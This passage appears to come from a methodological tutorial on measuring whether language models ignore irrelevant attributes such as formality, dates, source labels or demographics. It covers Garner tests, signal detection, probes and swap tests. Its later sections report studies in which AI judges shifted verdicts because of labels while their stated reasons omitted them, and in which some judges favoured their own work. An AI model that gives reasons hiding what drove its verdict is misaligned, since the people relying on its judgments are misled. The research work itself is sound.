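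**Placement.** In Borchert's script, people judge the tilt of a line. The irrelevant colour belongs either to the line or to a box around it. A text version could keep all the reviews in one style and put a short note from the shop above each one, varying only the note's formality. If this causes as much interference as varying the formality of the reviews, the interference does not depend on the same words carrying both style and opinion.

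**Number of conversations.** One set of eight conversations is too small to detect a difference of .05. With ten sets and the first eight reviews of each conversation left out, the baseline and filtering conditions have 1,760 scored judgments each. If these were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(.92 × .08 / 1,760 + .87 × .13 / 1,760) ≈ .010.

But judgments from the same conversation may be correlated. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. With 88 judgments per conversation and a correlation of just .02, the variance is 2.7 times as large and the standard error rises to about .017. Interference of .05 would still be about three standard errors from zero, but interference of .02 would be hard to detect.

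### Other causes of a lower filtering score

Accuracy could also fall for reasons other than a failure to ignore formality, such as the length of the conversation, a tendency to repeat the last answer, or chance patterns in the order of the reviews.

#### Context length

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew longer, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information and nothing in the input distracted them.

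Length matters because formal writing tends to be longer. If each review were one sentence of the average length in Yu and colleagues' dataset, 96 formal reviews would total about 7,700 characters and 96 informal ones about 4,700. A filtering conversation would total about 6,200, the average of the two baselines, so the effect of length would cancel out if every extra character reduced accuracy by the same amount. But if accuracy dropped only beyond 7,000 characters, length would lower accuracy in the formal baseline and not in the filtering conversations, which could hide real interference.

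The best solution is to write the two versions of each review at equal length. When that would make the writing unnatural, the tester can pad the shorter histories with unrelated text. As a related control, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* recommends comparing material that may disrupt a model with an irrelevant block at least as long. For this test, that means replacing the earlier reviews with unrelated text of the same length. If accuracy falls just as much, length alone, without variation in style, can explain the drop.

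#### Copying the last answer

Suppose that on 10% of trials the model simply repeats the last answer in the conversation, and on the rest it is 92% accurate. If the last answer is always correct, copying gives the right answer when the verdict is the same as on the previous trial and the wrong one when it has changed:

same verdict as before: .90 × .92 + .10 × 1 = .928

different verdict: .90 × .92 + .10 × 0 = .828

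With equal numbers of both, overall accuracy is .878, almost as low as in the filtering example. If the model copied in filtering but not in baseline, copying would account for most of the apparent interference. Copying can be detected from the difference between the two accuracies, .928 − .828, which equals the copying rate of .10. Distraction by style alone would lower both accuracies equally.

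A model may be more likely to copy its last answer, such as "positive", when the new review is in the same style as the previous one, much as people seem to retrieve a stored pair when they encounter part of it again. The style always repeats in a baseline conversation, so only the filtering conversations can show whether style affects copying.

#### Changes from one review to the next

The tester can split a model's interference into the same two parts as in Burns's colour experiment, a method that comes from *Decomposing the Garner interference paradigm*. Suppose accuracy in filtering is .89 when the style is the same as on the previous trial and .85 when it has changed. With equal numbers of both,

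cost on trials where the style repeats: .92 − .89 = .03

added cost of changes: ½ × (.89 − .85) = .02

The two parts add up to the total interference of .05. In this example, most of the loss is present even when the style has just repeated. Lin and Little call this part of the loss in people "stimulus uncertainty", because the human filtering block has more stimuli. That name does not fit the model's test, because every conversation has 96 different reviews. The model's loss would have to come from something else about a mixed conversation, such as the style of reviews further back.

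#### Accidental correlations

Over a whole filtering conversation, formality is unrelated to the verdict, but over a few reviews the two may seem related. If half of eight reviews are positive and half are formal, with random order and pairing, there is a 49% chance that at least six will fit one rule, either "formal means positive" or "formal means negative". A model that learns from the conversation could pick up such a rule and apply it to reviews that break it. This can't happen in a baseline conversation, where the style never changes, so the resulting errors would count as interference.

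To limit the problem, each successive group of eight reviews in a filtering conversation should contain two of each kind: positive formal, positive informal, negative formal and negative informal. Short runs of reviews can still favour one rule, so before each trial the tester should record the number of earlier reviews that fit "formal means positive" minus the number that fit the opposite rule. If the model leans more towards "positive" on formal reviews when this difference is high, it is probably learning from the accidental pattern.

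### The statistical model

A regression can estimate these influences together. The outcome is the model's answer on each scored trial of the baseline and filtering conversations. The basic version is

log-odds of "positive" = b₀ + b₁V + b₂S + b₃F + b₄VF + b₅SF + b₆P + item + conversation.

V is the true verdict, coded ½ for positive and −½ for negative. S is the style, ½ for formal and −½ for informal. F is 1 in a filtering conversation and 0 in a baseline. P is the previous answer, coded like the verdict. The products VF and SF allow the effects of verdict and style to differ between the two kinds of conversation.

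| Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b₀ | The general lean towards "positive" in baseline |
| b₁ | How strongly the answer follows the true verdict in baseline |
| b₂ | How far formality pushes the answer towards "positive" in baseline, which is leakage |
| b₃ | The change in the general lean towards "positive" in filtering |
| b₄ | The change in how strongly the answer follows the verdict in filtering; a negative value indicates interference |
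| b₅ | The change in the effect of formality in filtering |
| b₆ | The pull of the previous answer; a positive value suggests copying |

Garner interference, or poorer judgment in filtering, shows up mainly in b₄. The coefficient for block type, b₃, doesn't measure it because the outcome is the model's answer, not whether that answer was right. If the model said "positive" more often in filtering, b₃ would be positive even if the gains in accuracy on positive reviews made up for the losses on negative ones.

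The four-cell examples show how b₄ and b₅ work together. The values below come from averaging the log-odds in the cells, without accounting for the previous answer or for differences between items and between conversations.

| | Equal losses | Style matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of verdict in baseline (b₁) | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| Effect of style in baseline (b₂) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Change in effect of verdict (b₄) | −1.20 | −0.77 |
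| Change in effect of style (b₅) | −0.33 | +0.77 |

At baseline, formality multiplies the odds of "positive" by about 2.4 (e^0.87). In both filtering examples the answer follows the verdict less closely, but the influence of style grows only in the second. The −0.33 under equal losses arises even though the congruity effect stayed at .06, because a six-point difference is a smaller change in log-odds when accuracy is lower. The tester should therefore report the congruity effect in percentage points alongside the coefficients.

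The earlier controls enter the regression as additional terms. The product of P and F tests whether copying is stronger in filtering, and the product of P and an indicator for whether the style has just repeated tests whether copying depends on style. The product of the running tally and S measures learning from accidental correlations. The product of trial number and V tests whether judgment deteriorates as the conversation grows. The roving baseline needs its own indicator, multiplied by the same variables as F. The correlated conversations are better left out of this regression, because style and verdict cannot vary separately within each of them.

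The item and conversation terms are *random effects*, which allow for differences between individual reviews and between conversations. One review may sound warmer than another whatever its style, and ignoring such differences would make the results look more certain than they are. In Temkit's data, differences between items accounted for 6.6% of the variation in the bias score, while differences between the 12 models accounted for 2.6%.

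The analysis should let the effect of V vary between conversations, just as Burns let the effect of the filtering block vary between people. A single random effect per conversation covers only a conversation's general lean towards "positive", but some conversations may also be more accurate than others by chance, perhaps because of the order of the reviews. Since each conversation is either baseline or filtering, such differences can look like interference. Without this adjustment, a few unusually poor filtering conversations could make b₄ appear statistically reliable.

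Replies that are neither "positive" nor "negative" need a separate analysis. Temkit could not classify 9.7% of the answers to items that appeared alone, compared with 6.3% to 7.4% of the answers to items that followed a history, perhaps because earlier answers showed the models what format to use. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* handles such replies in two stages. It first models whether a reply follows the required format, then analyses correctness only among the replies that do. In a filtering test, the first stage would show whether varying the style also makes the model more likely to give an unusable reply.

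## Whether two dimensions can be separated

A filtering test requires varying one property of a text while holding another constant. This is easy with coloured words, because any word can appear in any colour. In ordinary prose, properties such as politeness, competence and dialect often depend on the same words. "Could you perhaps check these figures?" is more polite than "Check these figures", but "perhaps" also makes the writer sound less certain that the figures are wrong.

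Apparent leakage between two properties can come from the model, the texts or the question. Suppose an employer asks a model to rate applicants' bookkeeping experience and ignore their dialect. One applicant writes "I done the accounts for six years" and another writes "I did the accounts for six years". Both claim the same experience, so if the model rates the first one lower, the difference comes from the model. If the second applicant had written "I managed the accounts for six years", the difference would come from the texts, because managing accounts suggests more responsibility than doing them and a higher rating is reasonable. If the employer had asked how well each applicant writes standard English, dialect would be part of the answer, so telling the model to ignore it would make no sense.

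### General recognition theory

Garner called two dimensions separable when people judged one equally fast however the other varied. This definition describes people's performance but doesn't explain it. General recognition theory, which Ashby and Townsend introduced in 1986, describes what might happen inside the observer. It extends signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well someone can tell two cases apart from how cautiously they set their criterion for responding (*Signal Detection Theory*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

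General recognition theory represents the internal effect of each stimulus as a point with one coordinate per dimension. A review would have one coordinate for how favourable it seems and another for how formal. Reviews of the same kind produce slightly different effects, so each of the four kinds, such as formal positive reviews, forms a cloud of points. The observer sets a cut-off on favourability and answers "positive" for every point above it.

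The same stimulus affects a person differently on different occasions, but a language model computes nearly the same activations whenever it receives the same text. The spread of a model's cloud of activations must therefore come from differences between the reviews.

The theory then defines two ways in which formality could fail to matter. *Perceptual separability* means that formality does not change the distribution of favourability. If x is how favourable a review seems,

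p(x | positive, formal) = p(x | positive, informal),

and the same holds for negative reviews. *Decisional separability* means that the observer uses the same cut-off for formal and informal reviews. A third property, *perceptual independence*, concerns a single kind of stimulus. It fails if, among the formal positive reviews alone, those that seem more formal also tend to seem more favourable.

The invented accuracies from the separate-call example show how the calculation works. Treat "positive" as the signal. A *hit* is then a positive review that the model labels positive, and a *false alarm* is a negative review that it labels positive. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. The usual formulas, which *Neural excitability and sensory input determine intensity perception with opposing directions*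 applied to people's judgments of strong and weak stimuli, are

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)].

| | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | .96 | .12 | 1.751 | −1.175 | 2.93 | −0.29 |
| Informal | .90 | .06 | 1.282 | −1.555 | 2.84 | +0.14 |

The *sensitivity* d′ is the distance between the positive and negative reviews in standard deviations. The *criterion* c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative value means the model favours "positive". This model distinguishes positive from negative reviews about equally well in both styles, but its criterion differs by more than 0.4 between the two.

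Establishing such a shift in a real test would take more reviews than the filtering protocol uses. With 48 positive and 48 negative reviews in each style, the standard error of the difference in c is about 0.28 if the judgments are independent, so a shift of 0.4 could be due to chance. Four times as many reviews would halve the standard error.

### Two explanations for one set of answers

The model may read both styles alike but apply a more lenient standard to formal reviews, or formal reviews may seem more favourable to it. Either would produce the same answers, with almost no change in d′. The table places both explanations on one scale, measured in standard deviations, with zero halfway between the negative and positive informal reviews.

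| | Average negative review | Average positive review | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal reviews | −1.42 | 1.42 | 0.14 |
| Formal reviews, if the cut-off moved | −1.46 | 1.46 | −0.29 |
| Formal reviews, if their favourability moved | −1.04 | 1.89 | 0.14 |

In the last two rows, the average positive review lies 1.75 above the cut-off and the average negative one about 1.18 below it, so both rows predict 96% hits and 12% false alarms. Decisional separability fails in the second row, and perceptual separability fails in the third because every formal review seems a little more favourable than its informal version.

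Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated visual illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards than when they point inwards. Their simulated observers judged whether lines of 5 and 7 centimetres were short or long. The tails changed only the perceived length, and the cut-off stayed at 6 centimetres throughout. The illusion nevertheless appeared in c and left d′ unchanged. (Their printed formula for c omits the factor of −½, so its signs are the reverse of those used here.)

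The mistake has affected real research. When two moving objects meet on a screen, people more often report that they bounced if a sound plays at that moment. One experiment on this effect found that the sound changed c but not d′. The researchers concluded that the sound influenced decisions, and they found no sign that it changed what people saw. Witt and colleagues object that a perceptual bias would produce the same numbers. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* makes the same point about most tasks with two possible answers.

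Log-probability margins show roughly how far each review lies from the cut-off, but they do not settle the question either. Raising the favourability of every formal review by one unit changes that distance by the same amount as lowering the cut-off by one unit.

Garner interference is also an unreliable guide, because it can occur even when both kinds of separability hold. The tutorial *Testing separability and independence of perceptual dimensions with general recognition theory* therefore recommends an extra comparison within the filtering block, where differences between blocks cannot distort the result. The observer should be equally accurate on a given value of the relevant dimension whatever the value of the irrelevant one. The example model would fail this test, because its accuracy on positive reviews depends on their style. A failure shows that at least one kind of separability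 does not hold, but not which one.

The tutorial recommends answering this question with an *identification task*, in which people report both properties of every stimulus. With four kinds of stimulus and four possible answers, each person's results form a table of 16 counts. The analysis uses the pattern of errors and fits everyone's table at once. It assumes that people perceive the stimuli in a similar way but place their cut-offs differently, and this assumption makes it possible to tell the two explanations apart.

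Fitousi applied this analysis to angry and happy faces. In the Garner test, 28 students showed no reliable interference, whether they judged emotion or gender. Another 30 students saw the same faces for 40 milliseconds each and reported both properties, with 68% accuracy. Their results violated perceptual and decisional separability for both dimensions. Perceptual independence also failed. Among angry men, the faces that seemed more masculine also seemed angrier, while among happy men they seemed less happy. The two tests used different people and very different viewing times, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, finding no interference in a Garner test is weak evidence that two dimensions are separable in the sense of this theory.

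A language model could do the identification task by reporting both the verdict and the style of each review. Researchers would need a substitute for the differences between people. They could vary the instruction, for example by asking the model to answer "positive" only when it is certain, or whenever it is in doubt. These instructions should come after the review so that they cannot change how the model encodes it. Researchers would still have to assume that the instructions change only the cut-off for answering "positive", and not which parts of the review the model uses.

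### Evidence from inside the model

If a model's weights are open, a tester can also examine its activations. The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the verdict, from those activations.

Soto, Vucovich and Ashby (2018), in *Linking signal detection theory and encoding models to reveal independent neural representations*, worked out what such classifiers can show about the brain, and their argument applies equally to language models. Suppose two activations encode the verdict, and formal writing adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. A probe that adds the two activations gives the same reading for both styles, while a probe that uses only the first reads 1 higher for formal reviews. So if a verdict probe shifts with style, style has changed the activations it reads. If the probe doesn't shift, the result is inconclusive, because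 the rest of the model may combine the same activations differently. The tester must use the same probe for both styles, since a separate probe for each could hide the shift.

In a language model, some shift in the probe's reading is almost inevitable because the same activations also encode style, so the size of the shift is more informative than whether it occurs. A shift of 0.4 standard deviations would match the third row of the table above, in which formal reviews seem more favourable. But the match would explain the model's answers only if the probe combined the activations the way the model does. Soto and colleagues note that this condition is very hard to meet in brain research. In a model, a tester can at least check it by changing the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the answer changes.

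*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) shows that a model may be unable to report a distinction that appears in its activations. In all six models tested, with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, the internal representations of two numbers were further apart than the numbers' sizes alone would predict when the pair crossed from one digit to two, as 9 and 10 do. The effect was absent around 15, where the digit count does not change. How a number is written therefore affected the representation that also carries its size. Yet the Llama, Mistral and Phi models could not report the distinction between one-digit and two-digit numbers when asked.

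#### Features that cannot be divided

A model might also store two properties together, with no separate part for each. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as one or more numbers that a model computes for some of its inputs. A feature with several numbers is *reducible* if rotating its axes can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together, and *irreducible* otherwise. Latitude and longitude are the paper's example of independent parts.

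Researchers found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Locating a day on the circle takes two numbers, and neither identifies the day by itself. Experiments that altered the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use them for arithmetic with days and months, which the shape alone would not have shown.

To try the test on reviews, a researcher would isolate the activations that carry verdict and formality, then rotate the axes to minimise the mutual information between the two parts. Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other and is zero when they are independent. Engels and colleagues call this minimum the *separability index*, and a low value means the feature is easy to divide.

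The result could mislead in two ways. First, if unhappy customers tend to write more formally, the two parts will be dependent even in a model that stores them separately, so the test needs equal numbers of reviews for each of the four combinations of verdict and formality. Second, the rotation with the lowest value may not line up with verdict and formality. A normally distributed cloud of points can always be rotated until its axes are independent, even if each new axis mixes verdict and formality.

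#### Overlapping directions

If verdict and formality each correspond to a direction in the activations, the angle between the directions determines how much changing one also changes the other. If the overlap is 0.2, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction, moving a review 2 units towards "formal" also moves it 0.4 units towards "positive", which is about the size of the shift in the example.

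*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) proves an upper limit on the side effects of changing one feature, which falls with the average squared overlap between features. The researchers also found that features became nearly orthogonal (at right angles) only when training penalized overlap. They applied this penalty to a network that splits activations into many features, placed the network in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it. In one example, they replaced the feature for the name Mike with one for the prefix "aqua" in a problem about letters to friends. The model then wrote about Aquaman and still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages a year.

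These results show that training can make features easier to change one at a time, but they provide little evidence about how well an unmodified model separates style from opinion. Even orthogonal directions would not guarantee unbiased answers. The proof assumes that the model reads out its features linearly, but the later layers of a transformer can combine features that were orthogonal in earlier layers.

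#### Separate subspaces

Two properties can share every neuron and still be separable. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, compared three ways of dividing a network's activations into one part per property. The strictest assigns each neuron to one part or the other. The next allows a rotation first, so each part is a *subspace*, a set of directions that may involve all the neurons. The most flexible allows stretching as well as rotation.

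For language models, the two properties were grammar and meaning. The grammar part should place a sentence close to others built on the same grammatical template, and the meaning part should place it close to its paraphrase. The researchers scored each part's advantage over the other at finding the right kind of neighbour, where 0 means no advantage and 1 means that only the intended part succeeded. In one small model, the scores were:

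| Division of the activations | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Whole neurons | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Rotation and stretching | 0.94 | 0.66 |

A tester who looked only for "formality neurons" could therefore wrongly conclude that a model cannot separate formality from opinion. Saha and colleagues point out that paraphrases in their data often share many words, so the score for meaning may partly reflect matching vocabulary.

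Finding neighbours also doesn't measure the model's behaviour. If formality had a separate subspace, later layers could ignore it, but they might not. Saha and colleagues got stronger evidence by removing one part at a time from small recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks. In networks whose neurons couldn't be usefully divided into groups, removing one subspace damaged one task much more than the other, and removing a second subspace did the reverse.

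The tester could apply the same method to the reviews by removing the formality subspace and recalculating d′ and c for both versions. If the difference in c disappears and d′ stays near 2.9, the bias depended on the formality subspace. If d′ falls as well, the removal has also destroyed information about the verdict. Even in the first case, the tester would need to find the layer where the shift first appeared to tell whether formality had changed the favourability of the reviews or the cut-off.

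### When an attribute should matter

All these methods measure dependence, and some dependence is correct. Formality should make no difference if the shop asks for a label, but it should affect the output if the shop asks the model to draft a reply in a tone that suits the customer. The two reviews are the same in both cases, so we have to look at the task to judge whether the dependence is legitimate.

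Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into their test materials in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They made about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race, and labelled each pair under a policy developed with domain experts. A pair is *invariant* if both prompts should get the same response, *dependent* if a correct response needs the demographic information, and *agnostic* if either treatment is acceptable. To label a pair dependent, they had to cite the specific content that should differ.

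For invariant pairs, the requirement is

p(h | first prompt) ≈ p(h | second prompt),

where h stands for whatever matters to the task, including the response's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone. The wording can differ. A response may change "she" to "he", for example, without violating the requirement.

A test made up only of invariant pairs would reward a model that never uses the attribute. For example, Demir and colleagues first trained their model on 10,000 conversations that did not mention people, and it treated the groups alike but was unhelpful. Reinforcement learning then made its responses more helpful but widened the differences between groups. Their four countermeasures slowed this widening, but none prevented it. When they trained on both invariant and dependent pairs and applied the countermeasures only to the invariant ones, the model maintained the quality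 of its responses to the dependent ones.

An attention test needs some items where the model should ignore a feature and others where it should use it. Suppose a tester asks for a label, which shouldn't depend on formality, on half of the trials and a reply in a matching tone on the other half. A model that cannot detect formality would get a perfect invariance score on the labels but fail on the replies. A model that responds to formality everywhere would fail on the labels but do well on the replies. Only a model that uses formality when the task calls for it would do well on both, so success on both is much better evidence of instructed focus than an unchanged label.

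The format of the answer affects what the test can detect. One countermeasure trained the model to give the same next-token probabilities under both prompts. The trained model did well on benchmarks with fixed answer options but fell well behind in open-ended responses, where it inserted short demographic phrases into otherwise similar text. A model could likewise give two reviews the same label and still write a more patronising reply to the informal one.

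The labels are open to dispute. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that deciding when demographic information should change a response is a normative judgment, and they plan to release the prompt pairs without their scoring rubrics. Formality raises a similar but smaller problem. Someone could reasonably argue that a customer who writes a formal complaint is more dissatisfied than one who writes "rubbish lol". If the shop agrees, a model isn't wrong to rate the formal complaint lower.

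### Checking a pair before the test

The following procedure combines these precautions. It uses verdict and formality as the example, but would work for any two properties of a text.

1. Decide what the answer may depend on. Before running the model, have at least two people independently label each item as invariant, dependent or agnostic for the exact question the model will receive. Rewrite the question if they keep disagreeing.

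2. Write every item in all four combinations and list the claims in each version. If the informal review says that the kettle leaked twice and the buyer wants a refund, the formal one has to say so too. Match the lengths as well, and look for words that change the strength of an opinion, such as "unsatisfactory" for "rubbish".

3. Collect human ratings of both properties. One group rates how much the reviewer liked the product and another rates formality, with each person seeing only one version of an item. It is worth asking about likely stowaways too, such as how confident or angry the writer sounds. If positive reviews average 6.2 out of 7 in the informal version and 5.6 in the formal one, the rewriting has probably weakened the praise. Set the largest acceptable difference in advance. A statistically insignificant difference is not enough, because a small group of raters could easily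 miss a real one. Ratings can reveal an overlap that a Garner test does not: in the study of angry and surprised faces by Le Gal and Bruce, which found no Garner interference, people still rated the surprised faces as more feminine.

4. Check that the model can judge each property, and make the items hard enough to produce errors. For the identification task, the tutorial on general recognition theory recommends an error rate of about 25% to 35%. The example model, with 8% errors, would need less clear-cut reviews. If every answer in a cell is correct, z is infinite and d′ has no value. The tutorial's software replaces 100% with a number just below it, whose z is about 6.4, so the resulting d′ mostly reflects that substitution.

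5. Have the model report both properties of each review, in separate calls. Calculate d′ and c for the verdict at each level of formality, then for formality at each level of the verdict. With open weights, add a probe and an intervention on the activations.

6. Run two comparison pairs through the same steps. The verdict and the colour of the kettle should be easy to separate, while the verdict and the writer's enthusiasm should not be. If the method cannot tell these two pairs apart, its result for formality means little.

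7. Repeat the check with reviews of other products by different writers. Four kinds of stimulus can be separable in one set of materials and not in another, as the experiments with long and round faces showed.

If people find the two versions equally favourable and the model's criterion still shifts, the model is the likely source of the leakage, and the pair is suitable for a filtering test. If the raters' judgments shift too, the tester should suspect the texts first. But the raters may share the model's bias, particularly with dialect, where prejudice could lower their ratings of a competent applicant. To check for this, the tester can show a new group both versions side by side and ask which claims differ. If the new group finds no difference in the claims, the first raters' agreement with the model doesn't show that the texts caused the shift.

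## Leakage in judgments that resemble real use

A company might use a language model to pick the better of two chatbot answers or to screen loan applications. These judgments often have no agreed right answer. The property that shouldn't matter, such as the date on an answer or the applicant's gender, may take up a single line of the prompt. Researchers usually look for leakage by changing that property and checking whether the verdict changes.

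### The swap test

In a *swap test*, the model judges each item twice, with only the irrelevant property changed, and the tester counts how often the verdict changes. Comparing formal and informal versions of the shop's 100 reviews was an example.

Unlike a conflict test, a swap test does not need a right answer. When there is one, the same verdicts can be used for both tests. Suppose a model compares a good answer with a poor one, and the prompt attributes one of them to an expert. The trial is congruent if the good answer is attributed to the expert and incongruent if the poor one is. Over 100 such pairs, moving the attribution from the good answer to the poor one might turn 12 right verdicts wrong and 2 wrong verdicts right. Accuracy would then fall by 10 percentage points, which is the congruity effect, but the swap would have changed 14 verdicts.

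A swap test also works when the model judges each item in a separate call, where Garner interference is always zero. But the test cannot show whether a varied series of items makes the model worse at judging all of them.

Swap tests of models that act as judges have found changes in both directions. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that people had already compared and gave the worse answer an attractive feature, such as a confident tone or a reference to an authority. In other pairs they changed only the text around the answers, for example by adding that 90% of people preferred the worse one. They don't mention telling the judges to ignore these additions when they describe the test. Depending on the judge, 10.2% to 42.4% of the initially correct verdicts became wrong.

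Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest figure, with 384 of its 4,504 verdicts changing from right to wrong. Another 291 changed from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only 2 points even though 15% of its verdicts changed. Some of these changes may be random variation.

### Present, ignored or deleted

A changed verdict shows leakage, but not what an order to ignore the property would have done. To find out, a tester needs three versions of each item:

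- the attribute is present, with no instruction about it;
- the attribute is present, with an order to ignore it;
- the attribute is absent, because the tester has deleted it.

A model that fully ignored the attribute would answer as it does when the attribute is deleted. If telling the model to ignore the attribute works, its answers should therefore move closer to those it gives after the deletion.

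Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, ran this comparison on GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They used 65 scenarios that require a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. "Yes" always favours the person. They wrote each scenario for every combination of two genders and four races, which made 520 prompts, and added a version of each scenario with race and gender removed and "they" as the pronoun. For every prompt they recorded the log-probability margin of "yes" over "no". The table gives the average distance, in nats, between this margin and the margin for the version without race and gender.

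| Race and gender present, with | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| An order to ignore them | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| An order not to discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| A request to answer as if it did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

All three instructions moved the models' answers further from the ones they gave without the information.

The instructions did partly reduce the differences between groups, which is compatible with the table. Suppose a model's margin is 1.0 with gender deleted, 1.5 for a man and 2.5 for a woman. The gap between the man and the woman is 1.0, and their average distance from the deleted version is also 1.0. If an instruction to ignore gender changes the two margins to 3.9 and 4.1, the gap shrinks to 0.2 but the average distance grows to 3.0. Something similar seems to have happened in the experiment, because both models leaned more towards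 "yes" under the instruction to ignore than after deletion.

The distance measures ignoring better than the gap between groups does, though the gap is the better measure of unequal treatment. A bank that approved every loan would treat men and women alike, but its decisions would differ from those it would have made without knowing their gender. The gaps did not close completely either. Both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly when it was told to ignore gender.

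Some individual biases changed direction. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 nats without an instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 nats when it was told to answer as if it did not know race and gender.

A shift of 3.85 nats multiplies or divides the odds by about 47, but how many decisions it reverses also depends on the original margins. Part of the distance may come from the pronoun "they" in the deleted version, but the pronoun cannot explain why the distance grew, because the same 520 texts appeared with and without the instructions.

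The wording of the instruction may itself affect the model's answer, for example by suggesting that a refusal would look unfair. A fourth version of the prompt could test this by deleting race and gender but keeping the instruction to ignore them. If the margin rises there too, the model is responding to the instruction and not to the person's race or gender.

### Date, source and author labels

Most studies of models as judges have not told the model to ignore irrelevant information. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. Labels below each pair gave either the date each text was written or who wrote it. One version might date the first text to 2025 and the second to 1950, while the other swapped the dates but kept the texts in place. The judge had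 to choose the better text and briefly explain why. For the explanations, the prompt told the judge to assess correctness and clarity but did not tell it to ignore the labels.

GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72 of 100 pairs when that explanation had the newer date, but in 42 when it had the older one, a shift of 30 points. The shift was 16 points on stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by 16 points on explanations and 4 on stories. Most source labels had smaller effects. The largest source-label effects were an 18-point advantage for "expert" over "unknown source" when GPT-4o judged explanations, and a 22-point advantage for "human" over "language model" when Gemini judged stories. None of the judges' reasons mentioned a label.

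Marioriyad and colleagues define their *verdict shift rate* as the share of verdicts that change, but they calculate it as the difference between two selection rates, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4o's shift of 30 points could therefore mean anywhere from 30 to 86 changed verdicts. There would be 30 if every change favoured the newer date, and 86 if 58 changes favoured the newer date and 28 favoured the older one.

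In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The prompt again did not tell the judges to ignore the labels. The table shows some of the results. Positive shifts are in favour of the label named first.

| Judge and texts | Labels | Shift (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
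|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | New or old | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | New or old | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B, explanations | New or old | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, explanations | Black or white author | −3 | 46% |

A judge asked for a brief reason need not mention every influence. But if a label decides the verdict in at least 71 of 100 pairs, a judge that always named the deciding factor would mention the label in at least 71% of its reasons. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the label. In the last row, by contrast, Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity but had no clear overall preference. Whether a judge mentions a label is therefore a poor guide to whether the label affected its verdict.

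Gender labels produced only small shifts, roughly between −6 and +4 points, and the judges never mentioned the labels in their reasons. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges were effectively insensitive to gender labels. Their measure cannot establish this, because changes in favour of men and changes in favour of women cancel each other out.

Some reliance on these labels may be reasonable. An explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and a judge that cannot check a claim has some reason to trust an expert. A preference for stories dated 2025 over the same stories dated 1950 is harder to defend. Across all labels and judges, the average shift was larger for stories (about 23 points) than for explanations (about 18).

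### A judge's own work

Many studies have found *self-preference*, in which models rate their own answers above those of other models. This can be hard to distinguish from a real difference in quality, because a strong model's answers may be better. A model might also respond to its own writing style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of style by having models judge choices instead of prose. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 of 200 ready-made story ingredients, such as events or characters, and did so 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections on four seven-point scales, without being told which model had made them.

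Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated its selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. This average fell to 0.003 points when they excluded two judges whose ratings almost all fell on two neighbouring scores.

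When the researchers kept all ten judges and allowed the degree of self-preference to differ between them, they again found no significant average effect. But self-preference varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points. Some judges may favour their own work while others mark it down, which would leave the average near zero.

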